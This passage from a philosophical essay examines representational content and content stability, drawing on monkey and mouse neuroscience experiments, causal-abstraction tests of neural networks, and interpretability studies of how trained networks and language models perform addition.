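A state with constant content can also affect the same later stage of processing by two routes. Shea's example, simplified from a description of the primate visual system, is an animal that intercepts moving objects. Cells that respond to colour affect an area that computes how surfaces are moving. They affect it directly, since neighbouring patches of the same colour probably belong to one surface, and indirectly, through a part that computes the motion of each small patch. According to Shea, the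 colour cells represent the same property of surfaces for both routes. Content has to be stable along each route. If the part that handles small patches used the colour cells' activity as a measure of brightness, the direct route would be unaffected, but the area where the routes join would combine results that did not belong together.

### Judging colour or motion

Shea applies the same reasoning to an experiment on monkeys. *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) describes how two macaques were trained to judge a cloud of moving red and green dots. On each trial, the shape and colour of a mark that the monkey looked at indicated whether to judge the dots' main direction or their main colour. The monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The same dots could require opposite answers depending on the task. If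 most dots were red and most were moving left, but the red target was on the right, the correct answer was the left target for direction and the right target for colour.

Both monkeys learned to use the relevant feature and largely ignore the other. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in and around an area that helps to control eye movements. They analysed 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons, most of which they recorded in separate sessions. Individual neurons usually responded to a mixture of the direction, the colour, the task and the coming choice, so the researchers looked for the axis in the whole population's activation space that corresponded to each variable.

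The researchers found no evidence in either monkey that the brain filtered out irrelevant motion before it reached the prefrontal cortex, although they had expected from earlier work on attention that it might filter out irrelevant features this way. Strong motion that the monkey should ignore moved prefrontal activity further along the direction representing motion than moderate motion that it should use, yet had almost no effect on its choice. The directions for motion, colour and choice were also much the same in both tasks. In one monkey, however, the activity pattern for colour closely resembled the pattern for a choice, so the researchers could not rule out early filtering of colour in that animal.

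Researchers trained an artificial network on a similar problem to find out how a system could use the same signal in one task and ignore it in another. Without any input, the network's activity settled at a point on a line, and the position of that point showed how far the evidence favoured one choice. A brief input pushed the activity off the line, and the network's connections then brought it back, possibly to a different point. Where it came back depended on what the researchers called the *selection vector*, which changed with the task.

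Invented numbers show how this works. Describe a state by three coordinates: its position along the line, and its displacement in the motion and colour directions. Let a pulse of motion be (1, 2, 0) and a pulse of colour (1, 0, 2). Suppose the selection vector is (1, 1, −½) in the motion task. To find where the activity returns to the line, multiply the matching coordinates of the pulse and the vector and add the products:

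- Motion pulse: 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 0 × (−½) = 3
- Colour pulse: 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + 2 × (−½) = 0

The motion pulse moves the network three units towards a choice, and the colour pulse has no lasting effect. If the vector is (1, −½, 1) in the colour task, the results reverse. The pulses are the same in both cases, but the part of the process that uses them has changed.

Shea concludes that the brain states have constant contents. In both tasks, one state represents that most dots are red and another that most are moving left. A further state represents which feature will bring a reward. He rejects the alternative that the population represents only motion in the motion task and only colour in the colour task, because it leaves out the difference that the colour states make in the colour task and the motion states make in the motion task. He accepts that some indeterminacy remains, for example between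 "most dots are red" and "the middle of the screen is mostly red".

The monkeys' brains may not select the relevant feature as the network does. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found that two kinds of model fitted prefrontal responses equally well. In one, the task changed how the prefrontal circuits processed their inputs, and in the other it slightly changed the inputs themselves. The directions may not be quite constant over time either. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, confirmed that the prefrontal cortex represents irrelevant as well as relevant features, but found that the representations change during a decision and that the activity rotates in a later phase. A part that read a single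 direction throughout might then need to account for how much time had passed.

In other tasks, the code itself seems to depend on the context. *Mechanistic decomposition and reduction in complex, context-sensitive systems* discusses an experiment in which monkeys had to remember two objects shown in sequence. When they only had to recognise the sequence later, the prefrontal cells for the second object were much more active during the delay than those for the first. When they had to reproduce the sequence, the two groups were equally active. A later part of the system that worked out the order of the objects from these activity levels would need information about which task the monkey was doing.

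### Representational drift

Over days or weeks, many neurons come to respond differently to the same situation, even though the animal's behavior doesn't change. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift*.

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed neurons in the parietal cortex of five mice for about a month. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. They had already learned to do this almost perfectly. On a given day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons predicted the trial type. But only about 2% of neurons did so on every day on which the researchers could identify them, and only about 7% kept a consistent relation to the mouse's behaviour and surroundings over 20 days. In separate mice, suppressing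 activity around this area on some trials reduced correct choices from about 85% to just above chance. The drifting activity was therefore probably part of how the mice did the task, although the suppression may also have affected neighbouring areas.

If another part of the brain uses this activity to decide where to turn, it has to get the same information from changing patterns. One proposal is that most of the changes don't affect what that part reads. Suppose a later cell adds up the activity of two neurons to represent how far the mouse has run, in centimetres. On Monday their activity levels are 30 and 10, and by the next week they are 10 and 30. Both neurons have changed a lot, but the sum is still 40. Researchers say that such a change lies in a *null dimension* of the readout. Driscoll and colleagues found some support for this proposal. Most of the neurons that changed gained or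 lost a preference for one kind of trial, and only about 5% switched to the opposite preference. A fixed readout of the population therefore still predicted the kind of trial better than chance after days or weeks, though less accurately over time.

Null dimensions probably can't be the whole answer. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed the same recordings and tried to recover the mouse's position, speed and direction of view from weighted sums of the neurons' activity. Of the neurons that responded strongly to a place in the maze, 60% changed their preferred place within two weeks and 80% within 30 days. One set of weights fitted to many days worked much better than it would have if the drift were random, but worse than a separate set for each day. Allowing the weights to change by about 12 to 25% from one session to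 the next was enough to match the performance of the separate sets.

Rule and colleagues also showed that a simple learning rule can make such changes. After each error, it changes every weight in proportion to the error and to that neuron's activity. In the example with two neurons, suppose both weights are 1 and the levels drift to 25 and 10, so the sum is 35 instead of 40, an error of 5. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights become 1.125 and 1.05, and the new sum is about 38.6. Further corrections bring it closer to 40. But the rule requires a measure of the readout's error. The researchers could calculate this from the mouse's true position, but a brain would have to get it from somewhere else, perhaps from reward or from senses whose codes are more stable.

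Another possibility is that areas drift together. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports that drift within single regions resembles a rotation of the whole population code. Such drift preserves the relations among the patterns for different situations, just as rotating a map preserves the distances between towns. If the area that receives the patterns changed in a matching way, it could still use them correctly.

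Some of the drift may not be a change in what the patterns stand for. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes some of it to changes in how animals take in a stimulus, which may cause a familiar picture to produce new activity. But *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* found that changes in running and arousal were too small to explain the drift in neurons' preferred orientations. Drift may also occur without learning. In *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, a simulated network drifted because its neurons randomly became easier or harder to excite, while the connections between them stayed the same.

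The amount of drift also differs between studies. *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* found that prefrontal neurons in behaving animals responded to places in significantly similar ways over 24 days. The correlation between their responses and those on the first day fell by only about 0.006 a day.

### Agreement across contexts

These cases suggest a more precise version of content stability. Let *c*₁ be the context in which one part produces a vehicle *w*, and *c*₂ the context in which another part uses it. The content can depend on the context as long as

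In₂(*w*, *c*₂) = Out₁(*w*, *c*₁)

in every case that the explanation covers. For the postcard, *c*₁ is Lisbon and *c*₂ is Oslo. For the chain of adders, both contexts are simply the wire that the voltage is on. For drifting neurons the context includes the day, and a memory that lasts for weeks might have to cross from one code to another. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal could lose an association it doesn't practise, because nothing would update the part that reads it.

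Variation in content is harmless when the sub-system that uses a vehicle tracks it, meaning that its use of the vehicle changes with the producer's context as the equation requires. The sub-system can do this through fixed wiring, by acting at the right time, by checking a further state such as a tag, or by continued learning. It is not enough for the content to vary by a rule. The fence machine has a definite rule, base eight in the adder and base ten in the doubler, but the doubler does not adjust for the base the adder used.

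The claim that a sub-system tracks the context is a claim about how it works, so it needs evidence. Otherwise we could defend any mistaken interpretation by inventing a context for each wrong answer. One way to check is to change the producer's context, keep the vehicle the same, and see whether the user responds differently. Suppose the fence machine's adder could be switched between base eight and base ten. It would write "14" for twelve in base eight and for fourteen in base ten. Given "14", a doubler that tracked the setting would write "30" in base eight and "28" in base ten, whereas the original doubler would write "28" both times.

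## Testing whether a trained network contains a given sub-system

Ramsey thought that his argument about sub-tasks justifies inner representations in classical theories, but not in theories of neural networks. On his view, as Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez report it, a network doesn't divide its task among sub-systems, so it has no interior input-output representations. Training adjusts the weights until the inputs produce the right outputs, and the units in between just pass activity along. Researchers had often found that similar inputs produce activations that cluster in activation space, and took these clusters as evidence of a representational scheme. Ramsey replied that the clusters are evidence of this only if we already assume that the units represent something.

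Against this, Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez appealed to a network that Geoffrey Hinton described in 1986. The network received a person and a family relation, and had to produce the relative who stood in that relation. After training, it could also infer relations that were not in its training data. They argued that the relations among the network's internal states matched the relations in the family, as in Ramsey's own example of a diagram with names and arrows. If the diagram's labels are representations because they belong to a model of the family, the network's states should be too. They added that Ramsey had mostly considered simple networks, in which activity flows in only one direction.

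This reply defends inner models but doesn't show that the network has interior input-output representations. Suppose the network has to find someone's mother's brother. Its states could mirror the family tree even if no part of it first finds the mother and passes a representation of her to another part that finds brothers. Two networks with the same layout can do the same task in different ways, depending on their weights, so general arguments about networks can't settle whether a particular one has such parts. But researchers can look for the parts by experiment, because they can record every activation in an artificial network and set any of them to a value they choose.

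In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for sub-systems by removing weights from trained networks. In one task, a network saw four images of two shapes. In three of the images, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could do this by checking separately for containment and contact, or by comparing each image with stored examples. After training, the researchers searched for a small subset of the weights that could detect containment but not contact. They then deleted this subset from the full network to see whether the network lost the first ability and kept the second. Many image and language networks separated their two sub-tasks substantially in such tests, though most did not do so perfectly.

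So Ramsey's generalisation was probably too strong. But these tests find the weights a sub-task depends on. They don't identify the states that carry the result of the containment check to the rest of the network, or show what those states stand for.

### Matching interventions

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) proposes a test that does identify such states. It describes both the network and the algorithm the network might be using as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. The variables are activations in the network's model, and might be "the sum" and "twice the sum" in the algorithm's.

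An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever value its own rule would have given it. Let *L* be the detailed model and *H* the simpler one. We need a map τ that translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and a map ω that pairs interventions on *L* with interventions on *H*. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In other words, if we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we get what the algorithm gives when we make the matching intervention on it.

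*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. Researchers therefore often also require each variable to correspond to its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, though some units may be in none.

Most experiments use *interchange interventions*. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the state that supposedly corresponds to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces that state with the recorded one. If the network implements the algorithm, its final answer should match the one the algorithm gives for the base input when that variable has its value from the source. The proportion of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the *interchange intervention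 accuracy*.

### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs (two squares and two circles) or in neither (a square with a circle and a star with a triangle). It is no if they match in only one pair.

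A simple circuit can do this with four binary digits, *A*₁ to *A*₄. One gate sets *B*₁ to 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. A second gate sets *B*₂ in the same way from *A*₃ and *A*₄. A third compares *B*₁ with *B*₂ and sets the answer *C* to 1 if they are equal. The circuit divides the task into sub-tasks, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are interior input-output representations in Ramsey's sense.

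The network has four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output unit. Every unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The first layer computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃. At most one of the first two units is above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between *x*₁ and *x*₂, called *d*₁. The other two units give *d*₂, the size of the difference between *x*₃ and *x*₄. The second layer computes *d*₁ − *d*₂, *d*₂ − *d*₁, *d*₁ and *d*₂. The output unit adds these four activations with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. An output of zero means yes, and anything above zero means no.

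The base input is 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair is unequal and the second is equal, so the answer should be no. The source input is 0, 0, 0, 1, whose second pair is unequal. The swap copies the values of the last two units of the first layer, which correspond to *B*₂, from the source run into the base run.

| | Source | Base | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
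| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output unit | 0.01 (no) | 0.01 (no) | 0 (yes) |
| *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C* in the circuit | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

After the swap, the network's answer is wrong for the digits it received but matches the circuit's answer when we set *B*₂ to 0. The later units behave as though the second pair were unequal.

The minus signs on the last two weights matter. If the weights were 0.99, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give an output of 1.98 and the answer "no", although both pairs are unequal. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a larger version of the network, whose formula also subtracts nearly all of each difference. With binary digits, weights of zero would also work, but the subtraction is needed when two pairs can differ by different amounts, as in the larger network, which codes each shape as a pair of random numbers.

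The example also shows that the test can assign the same content to two vehicles. The first two units of the first layer are at 1 and 0 when the first digit is larger, and at 0 and 1 when the second is larger. Both patterns count as "unequal" because the next layer only uses the sum of the two units. The test does not allow one vehicle to have two contents. In *Causal Abstraction*, an internal state gets the value that the algorithm's variable has for the same input, so the proposed match fails if one state occurs with two inputs for which the variable has different values.

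Somebody designed this network to match the circuit, but in a trained network a variable rarely has its own group of units. Suppose a network stores two digits, *a* and *b*, by setting one unit to *a* + *b* and another to *a* − *b*. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, both units are 1. To change *a* to 0 without changing *b*, we have to set both units to 0. Neither unit stands for *a*, but moving along one direction in activation space changes only *a*.

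Distributed alignment search is a method for finding such directions. It uses a map to translate the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, and translates the result back. It adjusts the map until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. In the original version, the map was a rotation of the activation space. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) used this method to match a trained network with the equality circuit and concluded that the network "truly implements" it.

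### A second circuit for the same task

Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task to show what can happen with maps other than rotations. Its first gate sets *D*₁ to 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal, just like the gate for *B*₁. But its second gate receives all four digits and sets *D*₂ to the final answer, which *C* copies, so nothing uses *D*₁.

The states of the second circuit can still be translated into states of the first, and back, without losing information. *B*₁ equals *D*₁, and *B*₂ is 1 exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. For 1, 0, 1, 1, both *D*₁ and *D*₂ are 0, so *B*₂ is 1, as it should be.

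With the input 1, 0, 1, 1, setting *B*₁ to 1 in the first circuit changes the answer from no to yes, but setting *D*₁ to 1 in the second changes nothing. To imitate the first intervention in the second circuit, we also have to replace the gate for *D*₂ with one that compares only *A*₃ and *A*₄. If ω can pair a simple intervention on one circuit with this kind of rewiring in the other, the first circuit is a causal abstraction of the second.

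Geiger and colleagues say that what represents the first pair's being the same in the second circuit can't be a set of activation patterns. They suggest thinking of the vehicle in terms of the operations that put the circuit into the relevant condition. This makes the vehicle very abstract, and it doesn't fit the role of representations in a task-decompositional explanation. *D*₁ carries the right information, but no other part uses it to represent anything. The intervention gives *B*₁ its effect by replacing the gate whose work we wanted to explain. Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, but they understand why someone would refuse to explain its success this way.

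### When the map does the work

The more freedom we have in choosing the map, the less a match tells us. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we allow any reversible map, we can match any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different states in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. They also assume that the inputs can be listed one by one, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

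In outline, every input produces its own state, so a map can relabel each state with both the value that the algorithm's variable should have and the identity of the input. Swapping in a different value creates a combination that no input produces. The map can translate this combination into any state we like, so we choose one that leads to the algorithm's answer. If we do this for every possible swap, the network passes the test perfectly.

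Whoever builds the map has to work out the algorithm's answers beforehand, which Cummins's requirement of directness was meant to exclude.

Researchers can train some of these maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment with three kinds of map. With rotations and other maps of the same power, the match became much worse in the third layer, which would suggest that the two comparisons are no longer separately available there. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy.

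They also tested language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model learned the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm with it at every step.

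A model with random weights can't complete these sentences, so the match doesn't explain an ability of the model. The match exists because the model's states still differ between inputs and the map was trained to turn those differences into correct answers.

### Restricting the map to straight lines

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers allow only linear ones. This restriction makes sense because a unit works from a weighted sum, so it can read a variable that lies along a direction in a single step. If only a complicated map can read a variable, it is less clear that any later part of the network reads it.

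In the experiment with names, linear maps followed the largest model's progress more closely and came near a perfect match only once it was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues could not turn this into a principled argument for linear maps, which sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself. Some networks also store information in other ways. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern indicates the symbol and its size indicates the symbol's position. Researchers who use only linear maps could therefore miss a sub-system that the network contains.

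Such tests can also seem to find a sub-system that isn't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no connections to later units. The model also has a separate direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two.

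Suppose the first coordinate of a state is the activation of the extra unit, −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". The second coordinate is the position along the verb direction, where a negative number leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Both subjects are singular, so the states are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new axes measure the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, up to a constant factor. The sum is −4 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". If we replace the sum for "the man" with the sum for "the woman" and keep the difference, the state becomes (0, 2). The verb coordinate is now positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are".

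The model appears to use a person's sex to choose between singular and plural, although the extra unit affects nothing. The map has carried information from a direction the model doesn't use to one it does. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can do this whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too. The paper also produces the effect in a real language model with a map slightly more flexible than a rotation.

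In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour shows that something is wrong, since it doesn't write "the woman are". The danger is greater when the model might well use the algorithm. In another model, the researchers found a direction that seemed to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. But when they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still answered 98.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 99.1% before. They could also use the carrying information to change answers by amounts other than ten. They note that models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the removal result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model did not use those dimensions.

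Some researchers would dispute the general conclusion. When an earlier paper described a similar illusion, in which one of the two directions had no effect on the output, critics replied that a real representation may lie partly along such a direction. This is true of some states, so the geometry of a map can give reason to suspect an illusion, but further experiments are needed to show whether the model normally relies on the state.

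### Inputs that nobody used to find the map

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They accept that even a strange map gives perfect control over the network, and so lets us answer any question about what the network would do if one of the algorithm's variables were different. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But they think that whether the algorithm explains what the network can do depends mainly on whether it predicts what the network will do in new cases.

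They imagine a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows. The state that stood for "these two faces have the same expression" should now stand for "these two arrows point the same way". If the child fails, the state at best represented sameness among the things already tested, not sameness in general.

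This seems a better criterion than simplicity alone, and it excludes some of the strange maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it with other names, the match largely disappeared. Geiger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task, for instance when prices were in an unfamiliar currency.

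The new inputs also have to differ from the old ones in some way that matters to the algorithm. The non-linear maps in the 2025 experiments did well on new examples of the same kind as their training examples, even for networks that could not do the task. Researchers may not know in advance which differences matter.

The demand for a perfect match can also be too strict. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal and so gives a wrong answer. We would naturally say that a state of the network misrepresents the pair. But an algorithm that tests equality correctly except for counting this pair as equal fits the network better than the fully correct original, and attributes no mistake to it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we might still prefer the original algorithm because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it, but the interventions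 don't provide either reason.

### From a match to a claim about content

An interchange intervention takes a vehicle that one part of the network produced in one context and passes it to later parts in another context. If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, the later parts have used the vehicle as if it had the content that the algorithm assigned to it in the first context. This tests content stability almost directly. Its limits are easiest to see in the fence machine, where we know what each part does.

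The proposed algorithm adds the two sides and doubles the sum. In a swap, we give the doubler the numeral that the adder writes for one field while the machine is working on another. We first test the machine without the look-up table. If we take "14" from the field of 7 metres by 5, the display shows "28" instead of "24", which exposes the mismatch between the adder's code and the doubler's. But if we try only the 21 fields whose two sides add up to less than eight, the machine passes for all 441 pairs. Over all 49 fields, it passes in 43% of cases.

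A high average can therefore come from a test set in which difficult cases are rare. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes the related point that the conditions under which researchers learn an abstraction affect how well it generalises.

With the look-up table, the machine passes the test for every pair of fields. The test compares the adder with everything after it, and the doubler and the table together treat "14" as twelve, although the doubler alone still treats it as fourteen.

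Adding a variable for the doubler's output doesn't detect this if we follow the rule in *Causal Abstraction*, which gives the numeral "28" the value that the algorithm has at that point, twenty-four. The machine passes again because the rule redefines the numeral, which hides the mismatch. To find the fault, we need evidence about the doubler's code that doesn't come from the algorithm under test. For example, we could give the doubler input from a part whose code we already know and see which numerals it produces.

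Some differences in content don't affect the answer. If the second part only tests whether the sum is even, no swap will reveal which number "14" represents in that part.

A failed swap is ambiguous too. Take the version of the machine that uses base eight for fences and base ten for posts. If we insert a "14" from a fence calculation into a post calculation, the doubler will double fourteen instead of twelve. This mismatch arises because we moved the numeral between tasks, which the machine never does, and swaps within each task would succeed.

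A successful test shows that a state has the same content for the parts before it as for the parts after it, as far as the final answer can reveal, for the inputs and interventions that the researchers tried. It doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs or about what happens between smaller parts that the researchers tested as one. The result also applies only to the network's weights at the time of the test, so the match may no longer hold after further training.

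## Adders found in trained networks

Many trained networks give correct sums, and researchers have traced how some of them do it. As with the fence machine, we can ask which part adds and whether other parts use its output as a representation of the sum.

### A network that adds on a clock

Seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 is three more than a full cycle of 12. We can also work this out with angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, measured clockwise from the top of the clock, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3 o'clock.

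A network can store an hour as a point on the edge of the clock. If the clock has a radius of 1, the point's height above the centre is the cosine of its angle, and its distance to the right of the centre is the sine. Adding the heights of two points doesn't give the height of the point for their sum. The cosine and sine of a sum of angles follow two identities instead:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

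sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 7, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 8, the cosine is −0.5 and the sine is about −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point at height 0 and distance 1 to the right is 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small network had learned to add in this way. It was a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, but it had only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, on a cycle of 113. The network first memorised these pairs and only much later began to answer the others correctly. According to their analysis, the trained network adds *a* and *b* in three steps:

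1. It looks up the cosines and sines of the angles for *a* and *b*.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is the cosine of the angle between *c* and *a* + *b*.

On the 12-hour clock, 3 would get a score of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 would get 0.87, and 9 would get −1. On a cycle of 113, neighbouring numbers would get almost equal scores. The network separates them by using five circles with different step sizes. On one circle, each number is 14 places further round than the last, so numbers that differ by 8 are next to each other (8 × 14 is 112, one place short of a full turn). On another, with steps of 35 places, the same two numbers are almost opposite. Only the right answer scores high on all five circles, so it has the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

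Nanda and colleagues used the output weights to find which directions in activation space the last step reads, then compared the activity along these directions with the cosines and sines of the sum. The match accounted for over 90% of the variation in each case. This is close to a direct check of content stability, because it identifies the code the last step uses from that step's own weights. Removing the five circles reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the other periodic components slightly improved its performance.

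### Angles or cosines

Which part of this network is the adder depends on what its states stand for. If the two coordinates of a point together stand for an angle, and the angle for a number, the adder is all the machinery for the second step. In the clock example, it receives 210 and 240 degrees and produces 90. If each coordinate stands for a cosine or a sine, the same machinery mostly multiplies. It multiplies four pairs of numbers, subtracts 0.43 from 0.43, and performs only one addition, which is of 0.25 and 0.75 rather than 7 and 8.

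These interpretations are compatible because they assign contents to different vehicles. A pair of coordinates can stand for an hour, but a single coordinate can't, since the cosine is 0 at both 3 and 9 o'clock. Adding angles breaks down into simpler tasks, the multiplications, much as a binary adder breaks down into circuits that add single digits. Still, an explanation that mentioned only cosines wouldn't explain why multiplying them is a step in adding hours.

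*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives yet another description of the algorithm, in which the network represents numbers as rotations and uses sines and cosines to combine the rotations. As with the sealed box, nothing in the weights determines whether the network is adding angles or combining rotations. The ambiguity matters less here because both descriptions have the same structure as adding hours and explain the same answers.

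We can also describe the network as five adders that do the same job and pool their results. Because 113 is prime, every circle has a separate place for each of the 113 numbers, so any one circle could identify the sum if the network read it precisely enough.

Other small networks add on a cycle by a different algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls the first algorithm "Clock" and this one "Pizza". Pizza can start from the point halfway between the two inputs. For 7 and 8, this point is at 225 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock again. For 1 and 2, it is at 45 degrees, and doubling gives 90. Both algorithms produce a state that stands for the sum, so intervening only on that state wouldn't reveal which one a network uses.

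### Numbers on several circles

Language models usually have to compute ordinary sums, which don't start again after 12 or 113. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three openly available models with six to eight billion weights. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

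They found that the models' states for numbers lie close to a shape they call a helix. It combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with four circles on which the numbers repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the circles work like this:

| Numbers repeat after | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
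| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The last circle identifies a number except for its hundreds, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle for odd and even numbers helps to rule out that error because it puts 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95.

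To test whether a model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the state for one number with a point on the helix for another. For example, they might replace the state for 20 in "20 + 59" with the point for 36 and measure how much the score of "95" rose. In GPT-J, the average rise was 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the replacement number's real state, recorded from a sum containing it. A smooth curve with the same number of terms raised the score by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

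In GPT-J, they divided the task among three groups of components. *Attention heads*, which copy information from one position in the text to another, bring the two numbers to the equals sign, the last position in the text, mostly in layers 9 to 14. *MLPs*, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, then produce a helix for the sum in layers 14 to 18. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for possible answers. The middle group is therefore the proposed adder. Its inputs must be states that stand for the two numbers, and its output must be a state that stands for their sum.

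The interventions support both contents, since states built from the fitted helices for the inputs and for the sum had nearly the same effects as the real ones. There is evidence that a part of GPT-J adds, but not that it breaks addition down into multiplications of cosines. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the identities for cosines and sines, but they couldn't isolate that step in the model. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. For other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, a helix captured less of what the model used than a general statistical summary did.

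### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) earlier studied nearly the same models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models) and reached a very different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules that no procedure organises.

One neuron, or a few, implements each rule. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 and thirty other numbers. Suppose that other neurons raise the scores of even numbers, numbers that end in 8, and numbers from 130 to 160. Then all four rules raise the score of 158, but only three raise the score of 156 or 168, so 158 scores highest even though no single rule picks it out.

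About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons by type of rule, such as rules about a range, a last digit or a remainder. They then switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. Switching off 25 neurons in each layer, chosen from all the rules relevant to a particular problem, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

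This account has no adder, but it still needs representations. The neuron in the example detects whether a difference is between 150 and 180. We can describe this as its sub-task only if its inputs stand for the two numbers and its activity stands for a fact about their difference. By contrast, the step that adds up the scores adds quantities of support, as two streams add their flows where they meet, and those quantities don't stand for 226 and 68.

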